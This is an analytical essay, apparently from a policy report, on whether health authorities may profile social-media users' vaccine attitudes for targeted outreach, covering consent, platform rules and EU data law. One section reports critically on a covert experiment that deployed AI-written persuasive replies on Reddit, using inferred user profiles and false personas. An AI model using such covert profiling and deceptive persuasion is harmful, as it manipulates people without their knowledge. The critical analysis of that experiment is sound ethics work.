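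An outdated label would do the most harm if people with power over the person used it. An employer could use it to turn away applicants who might object to a vaccination rule, and a life insurer could treat it as a sign of risk. These uses are possible but not documented. Governments, however, have threatened people who refuse vaccination. In June 2021 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, told Filipinos on television to choose between vaccination and jail, according to *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE. If he had carried out the threat, the police could have used a list of likely refusers to decide whom to check first.

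### Risks over the longer term

In *Social media interventions for precision public health*, published four years before the Twitter study, Dunn, Mandl and Coiera (2018) set out the risks of software that profiles people from social media and then tries to change their health behaviour. In the short term, they think there could be a backlash from people who discover they have been profiled, like the one that followed Facebook's experiment with users' moods.

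In the medium term, people who know that organisations monitor their posts may hide what they do. They may stop mentioning drugs or alcohol, or switch to coded language, as some Twitter users did when the company acted against hate speech. A pregnant woman might likewise stop asking publicly whether the vaccine is safe for her baby. She would then miss the answers that other people might have given her, and the software would have one fewer useful post to analyse.

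In the longer term, methods of manipulation may develop faster than people's defences, and commercial or political organisations may adapt health research for their own ends. These organisations need not follow the ethical rules that bind universities. Dunn and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy suspected of adapting research in social psychology to influence voters. They see real potential for these methods to improve health, but recommend caution until well-designed studies show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

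Labels of this kind are already sold. The Markup's *How political campaigns use your phone's location to target you* (2022) found that political data firms advertised voters' likely views on COVID-19 vaccine mandates. Murmuration designed its score to help campaigns that support vaccines, but an opponent with access to the scores could use them to choose whom to frighten. A file examined in The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) listed some 650,000 audience categories for advertisers, including one for adults to target with an attention-deficit drug. The firms listed as supplying the data were not always its original source, so somebody who wanted to correct a label might not know whom to ask.

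### How others have used people's doubts

Facebook once let advertisers choose people by their interest in "vaccine controversies". The category contained nearly 900,000 people, according to Business Standard's account of a 2019 *Guardian* investigation. *Vaccine-related advertising in the Facebook Ad Archive* found that a small set of anti-vaccine buyers had used Facebook advertisements to reach targeted audiences, and that 55% of anti-vaccine advertisements stressed harms from vaccines. These findings do not establish that the buyers used the "vaccine controversies" category, but it was available to them when the researchers collected the advertisements. In March 2019 Monika Bickert, a Facebook vice-president, announced in *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* that the company had removed the category.

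TimesLIVE reports that from spring 2020 to mid-2021, the US military ran fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines and other aid. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. The Chinese vaccine Sinovac was the main one available there for about a year. The military used a different message for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, telling them that China's vaccines might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine was permissible in any case.

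The accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. A senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." The military knew which worry was common in each region, so it did not need individual profiles. With hesitancy profiles, it could have singled out the people who had already expressed that worry.

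Misuse can also harm people who were never on a list. According to the same investigation, the US Central Intelligence Agency used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. When this became known, the backlash fell on an unrelated polio campaign and included attacks on health workers.

Profiles would still pose a risk if only a health authority held them, because the authority's own message can change. Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* describes an experiment with more than 2,900 American adults that compared two CDC statements on vaccines and autism. The older one said there was no scientific evidence of a link, and the newer one stressed uncertainty. People who read the newer statement perceived a higher risk of side effects and were less willing to get vaccinated. An agency that compiled a list of undecided parents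 while it used the older statement could later use that list to send them the newer one.

### An unwanted leaflet and a preventable disease

Defenders of the proposal can reply that these harms are small compared with those of the diseases that vaccines prevent. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Appel (2025) write in *Is this game the cure for anti-vaccination rot?* that modern vaccines have saved over 150 million lives, and they point to recent deaths of unvaccinated children from measles. If sending several thousand people a leaflet they did not need could prevent even one such death, most of them would probably forgive the intrusion.

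The reply is convincing if the leaflet is all a wrongly profiled person receives. The authority would have to send it privately and write it so that it does not harm the wrong reader. A leaflet that says where to get vaccinated and whom to ask about side effects is less likely to harm that reader than one that rebuts a conspiracy theory. The authority should also test the message on people it was not written for, since Nyhan and colleagues found their worst result in only one part of the public. It would also need to keep its general services running for the doubters the software missed.

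The reply that the leaflet is harmless is much less convincing if the authority keeps the profiles. The system would have labelled many people who never get the leaflet, and any of those labels could leak or pass to a new owner. The disease justifies sending the leaflet, but not keeping the labels afterwards. A measles outbreak would make the leaflet more urgent without making a stored label any more useful to the person it describes. If the leaflet is harmless, the authority could send it to everyone and would not need the profiles.

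## Whether public posts may be used without asking

People may object that nobody asked their permission, even if the software profiles them correctly and they come to no harm. All 805,336 people in the 2022 study had posted publicly, and many researchers think permission is unnecessary for public posts.

### The argument from public posting

In Relias Media's *Special series on Internet research challenges*, the computer scientist Amy Bruckman offers a student cafeteria as a comparison. Because it is a public place, she can sit there and count how many people drink sodas without asking permission, as long as she doesn't identify anyone. Tweets seem an even easier case because people write them for an audience. *The 'who' and 'what' of #diabetes on Twitter* (2015), a study of 2.7 million tweets, describes the view that Twitter's simple privacy settings are hard to misunderstand, so people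 who post publicly intend to.

Asking permission could also distort the results, because a health department that studied only the posts of people who agreed might miss the worries it was looking for. Advertisers and anti-vaccine campaigners can read public posts too, and a rule that applied only to health researchers would not stop them.

Some users accept the argument. Norval and Henderson (2017), in *Contextual Consent*, a position paper on health research, cite a study by Mikal and colleagues in which many participants felt that people who fail to protect their data have consented to its analysis. Norval and Henderson object that this view would mostly apply to people who have poor internet skills or share more widely than they realise.

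The cafeteria comparison also justifies less than it seems to, because Bruckman would only be counting drinks. Profiling is more like recording each student's name and lunches for a year, inferring which students worry about their weight, and sending them a leaflet about dieting.

### What ethics boards exempt

In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule govern much research on people but exempt some kinds of study. Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* reproduces the fourth exemption, which lets researchers reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available. If it isn't, they can still qualify if they record it in a form that does not readily identify anyone and do not contact or re-identify the people concerned. A committee of the US National Academies went further, finding that many studies of public information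 are not research on human subjects at all if nobody could reasonably expect privacy.

Weinzierl and Harabagiu report that their university's board found that their study "met the criteria for exemption #8(iii)". The number may be a mistake, because the eighth exemption in the current rules covers reusing information from people who gave broad consent to future research, and nobody had asked the Twitter users for that consent. The fourth exemption fits much better. Either way, the board exempted a study that collected tweets and profiled the people who wrote them. Sending those people a questionnaire or a persuasive message would be a new activity, because it goes beyond reusing existing information.

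Researchers who use public posts often add that they report only on groups. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), which did not go before the researchers' university ethics commission, reports that it used only public data and analysed no individual accounts. *Signals in the Noise* (2025) paraphrases every example tweet and presents its results in aggregate. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) did assign political views to accounts, but the researchers then removed the usernames, account numbers and tweet numbers from their coded data and kept the tweets on encrypted devices.

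An authority that targets outreach by hesitancy profile cannot rely on this second defence, because it has to keep each account linked to its label to know whom to write to.

An exemption also shows only that the rules do not require consent. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US government on protecting research participants, acknowledged in its *Considerations and Recommendations Concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations* (2013) that the rules were more than thirty years old and left many questions about internet research open.

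### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, every setting has norms about who may pass on what information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. She therefore rejects the idea that information is simply either private or public. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an infection, and the doctor can tell a specialist, without breaking a norm. But the doctor would violate the norms of medicine by giving the same information to the patient's employer.

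Norval and Henderson apply the theory to health posts. A person who is anxious about an operation and seeks support from other patients might not want medical researchers to read the post, while someone who describes a drug's side effects may hope a clinician will see it. In research they cite, people were more willing to share their location with a location-sharing study than with a health study, so the purpose of a request seems to matter as well as the data requested.

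Suppose a father tweets that his daughter's arm swelled up after her first dose and that he is nervous about the second. He expects friends, other parents and perhaps a few rude strangers to read this. If a health department stores the label "Concerned" beside his username, a government body now holds a judgement about him that he has never seen. Conway and O'Connor, whom Norval and Henderson quote, similarly argue that the threat to privacy comes from processing and spreading posts in ways the people who wrote them did not intend, rather than from reading them.

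Inference makes the objection stronger. The father chose to publish the tweet, but not the conclusion that he is open to persuasion, which he may not have reached himself. Schmitz and colleagues' software can even give a high anti-vaccine score to somebody who has never mentioned vaccines, and Chen and colleagues' method draws on posts by a user's contacts. Even a person who makes an account private cannot fully prevent this. *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2022), a study of birthday greetings, reports that users sometimes name protected accounts in public tweets, which can give away a birth date the owner would rather hide.

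Defenders of profiling can reply that people draw conclusions from one another's public behaviour all the time. A neighbour who follows the father on Twitter will also form an opinion of him, but the neighbour does not assess thousands of people, keep a file or speak for the state.

A harder problem for Nissenbaum's theory is that there may be no settled norm about health authorities using tweets. Norms also change, and people disagree about them. Her theory allows a new practice if it serves the purposes of a setting better than the old norms did, and proponents could argue that preventing measles serves the purposes of health care very well. But the father was talking to friends, not a clinic. If people stopped discussing their worries online because officials might be profiling them, the practice would damage the kind of conversation it relied on.

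### What users accept

Evidence on whether people accept research use of their public posts is mixed. *Account Verification on Social Media* cites earlier work in which some Twitter users did not know that researchers used public posts, and did not accept the practice. Most people Mikal and colleagues asked were comfortable with using social media to monitor depression across a population, largely on condition that the analysis was aggregated, anonymous and could not be used to target individuals. Outreach based on individual profiles would break that condition. Norval and Henderson caution that people who volunteer for such studies may not be typical.

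Much larger surveys have covered political advertising. *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* (Bon, Dommett and colleagues, 2024) used answers from 3,956 Americans in 2020, and from 4,920 Germans and 1,264 Dutch people in 2021. Respondents rated how acceptable it was for campaigners to target messages using nine kinds of personal information. The table gives the share who answered "fairly" or "very" acceptable for seven of these kinds, leaving out people who answered "don't know".

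| Information used | US | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Age | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Gender | 57% | 44% | 45% |
| Personality profile | 50% | 44% | 29% |
| Religious views | 47% | 32% | 45% |
| Major life events | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Sexual orientation | 39% | 27% | 21% |

The Dutch figures are less certain, because respondents rated only the kinds of information they believed campaigns already used.

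Political views ranked highest in all three countries, although they are less visible than age or gender. Bon and colleagues had expected this, since campaigns exist to mobilise voters, and contextual integrity would also predict it. The result gives proponents of vaccine outreach some encouragement, because if people accept a party using their political views, they might also accept a health authority using their attitudes to vaccines.

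But the question did not mention how the campaign had learned a voter's views. Bon and colleagues also cite an American survey, published by the Pew Research Center in 2020, in which 77% of respondents found it unacceptable for social media companies to use people's online activity to show them political advertisements. The surveys covered different organisations, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, many Americans seem to accept targeting based on political views but object to learning those views from online activity. Vaccine outreach by profile would use a relevant attitude, but it would learn that attitude from online activity, which fewer people seem to accept.

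Younger people and men were generally more accepting. So were Black Americans and Germans from migrant backgrounds, though less consistently when it came to political views. Health authorities should therefore not assume that minorities are the most opposed to targeting. Bon and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which people were less willing to comply with government health measures that required them to disclose their movements than with measures that only sent them information. None of these surveys covered the use of vaccine attitudes inferred from posts.

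### Collection, inference, contact and persuasion

"Using posts" covers four things that a person might accept or refuse separately. The last column shows how many people each would affect in the invented example of 100,000 users.

| Stage | What the person would be agreeing to | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The authority copies and keeps their posts | 100,000 |
| Inference | Software assigns them an attitude | 100,000 |
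| Contact | The authority sends them a questionnaire | 16,000 |
| Persuasion | The authority sends a message meant to change their mind | 1,460 |

Posting in public is at most permission to collect the posts. One person might be happy for a university to count her tweets in a monthly trend but object to having a label attached to her name. Another might welcome advice from the health department but not want it to read his posts. In two well-documented cases, organisations treated public posting as permission for much more than collection.

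### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on 29 October 2014. People signed up to monitor the accounts they followed. According to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, the software searched for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, and the charity offered guidance on how to help. The charity did not notify the person who wrote the tweet.

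Samaritans presented Radar as a safety net that would make friends less likely to miss a call for help. The charity assured users that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue".

Many of the people it hoped to protect disagreed. They worried that bullies and stalkers could sign up and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Supporters of the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* reported that many users felt less safe on Twitter and less likely to use it, which could cut them off from supportive friends. Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* describes the charity's suggestion that people opt out by making their tweets private or joining its whitelist. Objectors therefore had to give up their public audience or identify themselves to the organisation whose monitoring they opposed.

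Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It deleted all the data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepted that Samaritans had meant well but concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and had probably broken the law. In its letter to the charity, which a specialist blog published as Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator thought that few people would expect certain words in a tweet to trigger an email from Samaritans. It added that such an email carries more weight than the tweet, and that the software sometimes flagged people who were not in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine. Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar with help from academic linguists, but most of the testers had some connection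 to the project and many wanted it to succeed.

Radar was more intrusive than vaccine outreach would be in one respect, because it sent its guesses to third parties. But it had a more urgent justification, since a missed tweet could be followed by a death within hours. If that did not persuade people to accept unannounced monitoring, a health authority should not expect the benefits of vaccination to do so. The regulator knew of no complaints showing that anyone had suffered damage in the nine days. It still advised organisations not to collect the information if they cannot ask permission and doubt that people would be comfortable with the use.

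### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView has almost 4 million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that had not been deleted.

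The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the replies were based partly on these guesses. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the software wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best one, which a researcher then checked for harmful content.

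| Who wrote the reply | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with inferred attributes | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling people made no detectable difference. The researchers had models read up to 100 items by each person and gained about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. But the profiles covered demographic and political attributes, and a profile of people's reasons for holding a view might have helped more.

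The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views.

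The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The researchers' write-up mentions only the committee's approval. The university says the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. It first responded to the moderators' complaint by formally warning the principal investigator, and defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks "minimal". It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised, and the committee planned stricter reviews that would involve online communities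 beforehand.

Weinzierl and Harabagiu call the downside of a mistaken profile "minimal". The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers owe study participants information about even small risks, because participants are doing them a service.

The moderators did not object to every use of members' posts. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work, which tested models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and did not experiment on members. They also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They objected that this team had manipulated members instead of observing them. Members had agreed to persuasion only by people who followed the forum's rules, and they had not agreed to having things inferred about them. Zurich's data protection commissioner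 was particularly concerned about the apparent profiling.

A health authority that signed its messages would avoid the false identities that drew much of the anger. But even an honest message might be manipulative, and signing it would not make up for profiling people without telling them.

### Asking first

In *Ethical principles for infodemiology and infoveillance studies concerning infodemic management* (2023), Lotto, Hanjahanja-Phiri and colleagues call individual consent "unfeasible" for collections with hundreds of thousands of entries. They accept that participants then lose the right to withdraw. To compensate, they suggest that researchers publish a list of current studies, use only public posts, and anonymise or aggregate them.

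Their argument suits researchers who never intend to contact anyone. An authority planning outreach must have some way of contacting people, and could use it to ask permission. Asking all 100,000 users in the invented example would be more work than sending 16,000 questionnaires, and platforms may limit automated messages, but asking would still be possible.

Frequent requests for permission can become a nuisance. Norval and Henderson discuss "dynamic consent", in which people change their permissions whenever they like, and report that critics worry constant requests would come to seem trivial. They propose software that learns which uses people generally find appropriate and predicts what each person would allow. Such a prediction would itself be an inferred attitude. They recognise that one wrong guess could destroy trust in the system, so they would have the software suggest a setting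 for the person to approve.

If the authority asks for permission only after inferring people's attitudes, they can no longer refuse the profiling. Refusing the message may also add to their profile, because an official could easily take the refusal as further evidence of distrust.

Under an opt-in system, the authority would ask users before reading their posts. If 10% of the 100,000 users agreed, and undecided users agreed as often as everyone else, a system that finds 70% of undecided people would flag 700 of them instead of 7,000. But if the authority used the same request to ask about vaccines, and the same 10% answered, it would hear from 1,000 undecided people, and a questionnaire with 85% accuracy would correctly identify 850 of them. Profiling would be useful mainly for people who would rather share their posts than answer questions, or who want the authority to notice when their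 concerns change.

Letting users opt out would hardly reduce reach. If 5% objected, the system would still flag 6,650 undecided people. Few would object because most people leave default settings alone and many would never see the notice, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. As with Radar's whitelist, the authority would also need a list of objectors, which might look like a list of people who distrust the authority.

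### When a health authority does it

A health authority may not need approval from a research ethics board, because the Common Rule, as quoted by Karmanos Cancer Institute, lists public-health surveillance among the activities "deemed not to be research". According to federal guidance quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Public Health Surveillance Activities*, this exclusion covers only the parts of a project that serve surveillance, and the boundary between surveillance and research is hard to draw. SACHRP advises that a board must review any activity that falls outside the exclusion and counts as research, unless an exemption applies.

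Monitoring posts to learn that residents are worried about blood clots could plausibly count as surveillance. Sending persuasive messages to named individuals is harder to classify that way. But if the authority sends them only as a service, without trying to produce generalizable knowledge, it is not doing research either. It could then carry out the whole proposal without a review board's approval, whereas a university that randomly withheld the messages from half the recipients to find out whether they worked would normally need a review.

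Disease reporting is the best precedent for acting without consent. Doctors report measles cases to health authorities whether or not the patient agrees, and officials then contact people who may have caught it. Few people object, because an infected person can infect others within days and incomplete reporting could let an outbreak spread. In many places, the law also specifies which diseases doctors must report and to whom.

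Inferring attitudes from tweets has little in common with disease reporting. A person who doubts a vaccine may not be ill or even unvaccinated, and a list of such people would be incomplete because many people never post about vaccines. Patients can also find out that measles is reportable, but Lotto and colleagues observe that social media users often do not expect their data to be used for public-health surveillance, since user agreements do not specify it.

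An authority that reads posts in secret could also lose the trust its campaign depends on. In *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management*, Germani, Spitale and colleagues reviewed 103 publications to inform a WHO expert group on the ethics of social listening. Central themes included trust, privacy, transparency about data collection and community involvement. They blame a neglect of ethics during the pandemic for some of the decline in trust in health institutions. During a measles outbreak, an authority could reasonably read public posts to learn which rumours were circulating in a town, announce that it was doing so, and answer the rumours publicly without recording who had repeated them.

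## What platform rules and data law allow

An authority that had settled the moral questions about consent would still need the platform's permission and, in many countries, a legal basis. Researchers built the best-documented profiling systems from posts on X, whose current rules forbid the central step of the proposal. European data law also makes the proposal difficult to carry out, while American privacy laws mostly restrict companies.

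### The five steps under X's rules

Anyone who wants posts in bulk must use X's official programming interface, because X permanently bans people who scrape its pages. X's *Developer Policy* requires applicants to describe in writing how they will use the data. The description is binding, and they need X's approval before using the data in a substantially different way. X also requires government users to buy its Enterprise plan. A health department could therefore collect posts to track rumours, but it would need X's approval before using them to profile the people who wrote them.

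The proposal fails at its second step, inferring the profile. In its list of restricted uses, X tells developers never to infer or store information about a user's health or their political, religious or philosophical beliefs. X also prohibits "individual profiling or psychographic segmentation". Psychographic segmentation is a marketing term for grouping people by their attitudes and values, which fairly describes sorting users into hesitancy profiles. This rule seems to apply even if an authority argues that a worry about side effects is neither health information nor one of the listed beliefs. X does permit aggregate analysis that stores no usernames or other identifiers, so an authority could count the posts that mention blood clots but could not keep a list of who wrote them.

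Consent might make a difference. A shorter guide for developers from X bans profiling, tracking or monitoring users "without consent", but the list of restricted uses makes no exception for consent. An authority that asked people first could at least argue to X that its outreach should be allowed.

The guide also bars developers from using X's data to train any machine-learning model except X's own, Grok. The 2022 system used a language model trained on tweets, so a team repeating the work today would also break this rule unless it used a model that needed no further training. In 2018, before the study, Twitter prohibited developers from inferring sensitive information "like race or political affiliation", although whether that covered attitudes to vaccines is debatable.

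X's rules against spam also block the questionnaire. Software may send a direct message only to a user who has written first, and may reply only to someone who has already engaged with the account. X also bans bulk direct messages and uninvited mentions. The authority in the invented example therefore could not send its 16,000 questionnaires this way, or message 100,000 people to ask for permission. It could post a public invitation and answer whoever responded, but then the profiles would no longer determine who received the questionnaire.

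To write to people by post or email instead, the authority would have to link usernames to real people. X calls this "off-X matching" and normally requires the person's express, opt-in consent. Without consent, a developer may use only public data or information the person provided directly, and only in ways the person would reasonably expect. Suppose a woman gives her full name and town in her profile, and the health department finds her address in a public directory. Both the profile and the directory are public, but she would probably be surprised to get a letter about her tweets, and X tells developers not to make links that would surprise the user.

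Platform rules and data law affect the fourth step, writing the messages, the least. Communicators can base the messages on aggregate findings, but they need X's prior approval if AI will generate replies to users. Delivering the messages on X is subject to the same limits as the questionnaire.

### Advertising instead of direct messages

Advertising would avoid the ban on unsolicited messages, because the platform would show the message and the authority would not contact anyone. However, X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* bars advertisers from selecting people by health or by political, religious or philosophical beliefs, and from using keywords to do so indirectly. An authority that targeted ads at users who had searched for "vaccine injury" might break this rule even if it never built a profile.

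X also bars advertisements that imply the advertiser knows sensitive information about the reader, even if the advertiser does not. "Is your pregnancy making you unsure about the vaccine?" would break this rule, while "Common questions about vaccines in pregnancy" probably would not. The rule limits how closely advertisers can tailor a message, since addressing a person's particular worry may reveal that the sender knows about it.

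In the United States, X makes an exception that lets certified political campaign advertisers target people by political belief. A candidate who campaigned against vaccine mandates could therefore target an audience this way, but a health department could not. The department also could not take its list to another advertising company, because X forbids developers from using X content to target ads elsewhere.

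In 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook, also decided to remove detailed targeting options for sensitive topics such as health causes. Advertisers can still select people by age and location or upload a list of their own contacts. A health department might try to upload a list of undecided residents, but Meta forbids advertisers from sending it health information, which could include such a list.

### Whether a vaccine attitude is sensitive data in the EU

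A platform's rules are terms of a contract, and the usual penalty for breaking them is loss of access. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a law that applies to public posts as well as private ones. Article 9 prohibits processing data that concern health or reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. It does not list attitudes to vaccines, so whether it covers them probably depends on what a person has written.

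| Invented post | Likely status under Article 9 |
|---|---|
| "Had my second dose this morning." | Health data, because it reveals medical treatment |
| "I'm pregnant and don't know whether to have it." | Health data, because it reveals a pregnancy |
| "No government should force this on nurses." | Political opinion |
| "I've read the trials and the clots still worry me." | Uncertain, because it gives a view of a medicine but nothing about the author's health |

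The last post would be hard to classify as a philosophical belief. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), a father had been fined for not having his children vaccinated. The European Court of Human Rights held that his critical opinion of vaccination was not serious and coherent enough to count as a protected belief. The case concerned freedom of belief, not data protection, but it suggests that ordinary doubts about a vaccine would not qualify.

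The profile may be sensitive even if the post is not. In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an official website published declarations of interests. These could name a spouse or partner, which could reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information get the same protection as data that reveal it directly.

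One argument against this reading relied on the GDPR's wording, which protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health. "Concerning" could imply a more direct link, so inferences about health would get less protection. Wiggin, another law firm, explains that the Court rejected the argument because accepting it would have meant protecting some kinds of sensitive data more than others.

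An authority therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that it only inferred the attitude. The label "Mandate Debater" reveals a political opinion, and "Motivated" reveals that someone has probably been vaccinated. Software such as AVAXTAR raises a further problem, because the anti-vaccine accounts in its training data differed from the others largely in their political vocabulary. Taken literally, the ruling could make almost any long record of a person's posts sensitive. Courts may eventually limit it, but they are unlikely to do so in favour of a system designed to infer people's views on a medical treatment.

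### What "manifestly made public" covers

Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", and an authority that profiled public posts would probably try to rely on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, examined a very similar exception in an opinion on the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). The ECDC had been collecting tweets that contained disease-related keywords to detect outbreaks early, until April 2023, when X began charging for access to tweets.

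The EDPS (2023), citing the Court of Justice, explains that the exception applies when people voluntarily enter sensitive information and deliberately choose settings that make it available to everyone. Someone who tweets from a public account about having COVID-19 could meet this test. But the exception covers only what people disclose about themselves, so for the father who tweeted that his daughter's arm had swelled up after her first dose, it could cover his own nervousness but not her reaction.

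The EDPS also doubts that people who tweet about their health would reasonably expect a disease agency to process those tweets. It regards such reuse as new processing that needs its own legal basis, even if the tweet was public. The exception is therefore a weak justification for hesitancy profiles, which add conclusions that people never published.

In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta was not entitled to collect and analyse other data about his sexual orientation just because he had spoken about it publicly. By the same reasoning, if a woman tweets that she is undecided about a vaccine, her tweet does not entitle an authority to search the rest of her posts for the reason.

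### The European Commission's campaign on X

The best precedent for a public body targeting people by inferred attitude is a 2023 European Commission advertising campaign. The Commission paid X to show people in the Netherlands posts promoting a proposed law against online child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "chat control" because it could let authorities read private messages. According to the privacy organisation noyb, the Commission excluded users interested in keywords such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian".

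In a complaint to the EDPS, noyb argued that the Commission's keywords stood in for political opinions, since there was no other reason to exclude people interested in Brexit. The Commission had not asked anyone about their politics or compiled a list of conservatives, but the EDPS found that it had processed sensitive data illegally and reprimanded it. The case file, noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*, dates the decision to 13 December 2024. The EDPS imposed no fine because the Commission had already stopped the practice.

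heise online's *Advertising for chat control* reports the Commission's main defence, which was that the public interest justified the processing and that the EU treaty authorised it to inform people about its policies. The EDPS replied that a general power to inform the public does not permit political microtargeting, and that the Commission had not obtained explicit consent. A health authority would probably offer a similar defence, since most have a general duty to promote vaccination.

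The decision also makes it harder for an authority to pass responsibility to the platform. According to noyb, which had filed a separate complaint against X in the Netherlands, the EDPS held that the Commission was legally responsible for the processing, although X could be responsible as well. An authority that asked a platform to advertise to people who seemed hesitant could therefore be liable even if it never saw their names.

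The Commission was promoting a bill to voters, whereas vaccine advice is not necessarily political. A court might also be more sympathetic to a campaign against measles. But the decision is a clear warning for any campaign that selects or excludes people by their views on mandates.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in the GDPR. It makes no exception for public health or user consent. The Commission enforces the act against the largest platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches, which were an inadequate public library of advertisements, failure to give researchers access to data, and a misleading verification mark, according to IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*.

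### What the public-health exception would require

The GDPR lets authorities process sensitive data without consent if this is necessary for a public interest in public health, such as protection against serious cross-border threats. This is the most promising legal route for outreach based on hesitancy profiles. The EDPS opinion on the disease agency shows that its requirements are demanding, although a national authority would be supervised by its own country's regulator.

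The authority would first need a law that clearly allows the processing. The disease agency's founding regulation required it to collect and analyse information on threats to health, but did not mention monitoring social media. The EDPS considered the regulation too general, because people could not have foreseen from it that the agency would process their tweets. It recommended that legislators amend the regulation or that the agency adopt precise, published rules. Authorities that want to infer and influence people's attitudes would need a much more explicit mandate than a general duty to promote vaccination.

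They would also have to show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it works and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The disease agency had argued that checking posts by hand would be slower and take more staff. The EDPS replied that the agency had to show automated collection was "essential", not just the most convenient or cost-effective option.

Outreach based on profiling would struggle to pass this test. In the invented example, sending the questionnaire to everyone finds more undecided people than profiling users first. Profiling reduces the number of questionnaires sent, but that is mainly an argument about convenience and cost. Proponents could reply that unwanted questionnaires are also intrusive, or that an outbreak leaves no time to contact everyone. They would need evidence for either claim, and evidence that posts reveal indecision.

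Even if the processing is necessary, the authority must show that the benefit outweighs the intrusion. The EDPS lists several signs of a serious intrusion, including systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale and new technology, and says that two are usually enough. Outreach based on hesitancy profiles would involve all four. The EDPS treated the disease agency's pilot more leniently because, unlike this outreach, it did not aim to target individuals.

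An authority that profiles people would also find it harder to avoid telling them. The EDPS accepted that the disease agency did not have to notify each tweet's author, because the agency did not need to know who they were and would have had to collect more data to find out. An authority that plans to contact people cannot use this argument. The GDPR normally gives it at most a month to tell people that it has obtained their data from another source, and X forbids it to send that notice by automated message. The authority might claim that notifying everyone would take disproportionate effort and publish a general notice instead, but that claim would be hard to defend if it planned to send many of the same people a persuasive message.

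The disease agency has since resumed automated monitoring in a way that avoids most of these difficulties. *Internal Procedure on Automated Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* (Espinosa, 2026) describes a system that collects about 150,000 public posts a month from the platform Bluesky and counts them by topic, day and country. The agency keeps the original posts for about three months and can delete a user's data on request.

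### Reforms under negotiation

The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The text could change considerably before the Parliament and the member states agree.

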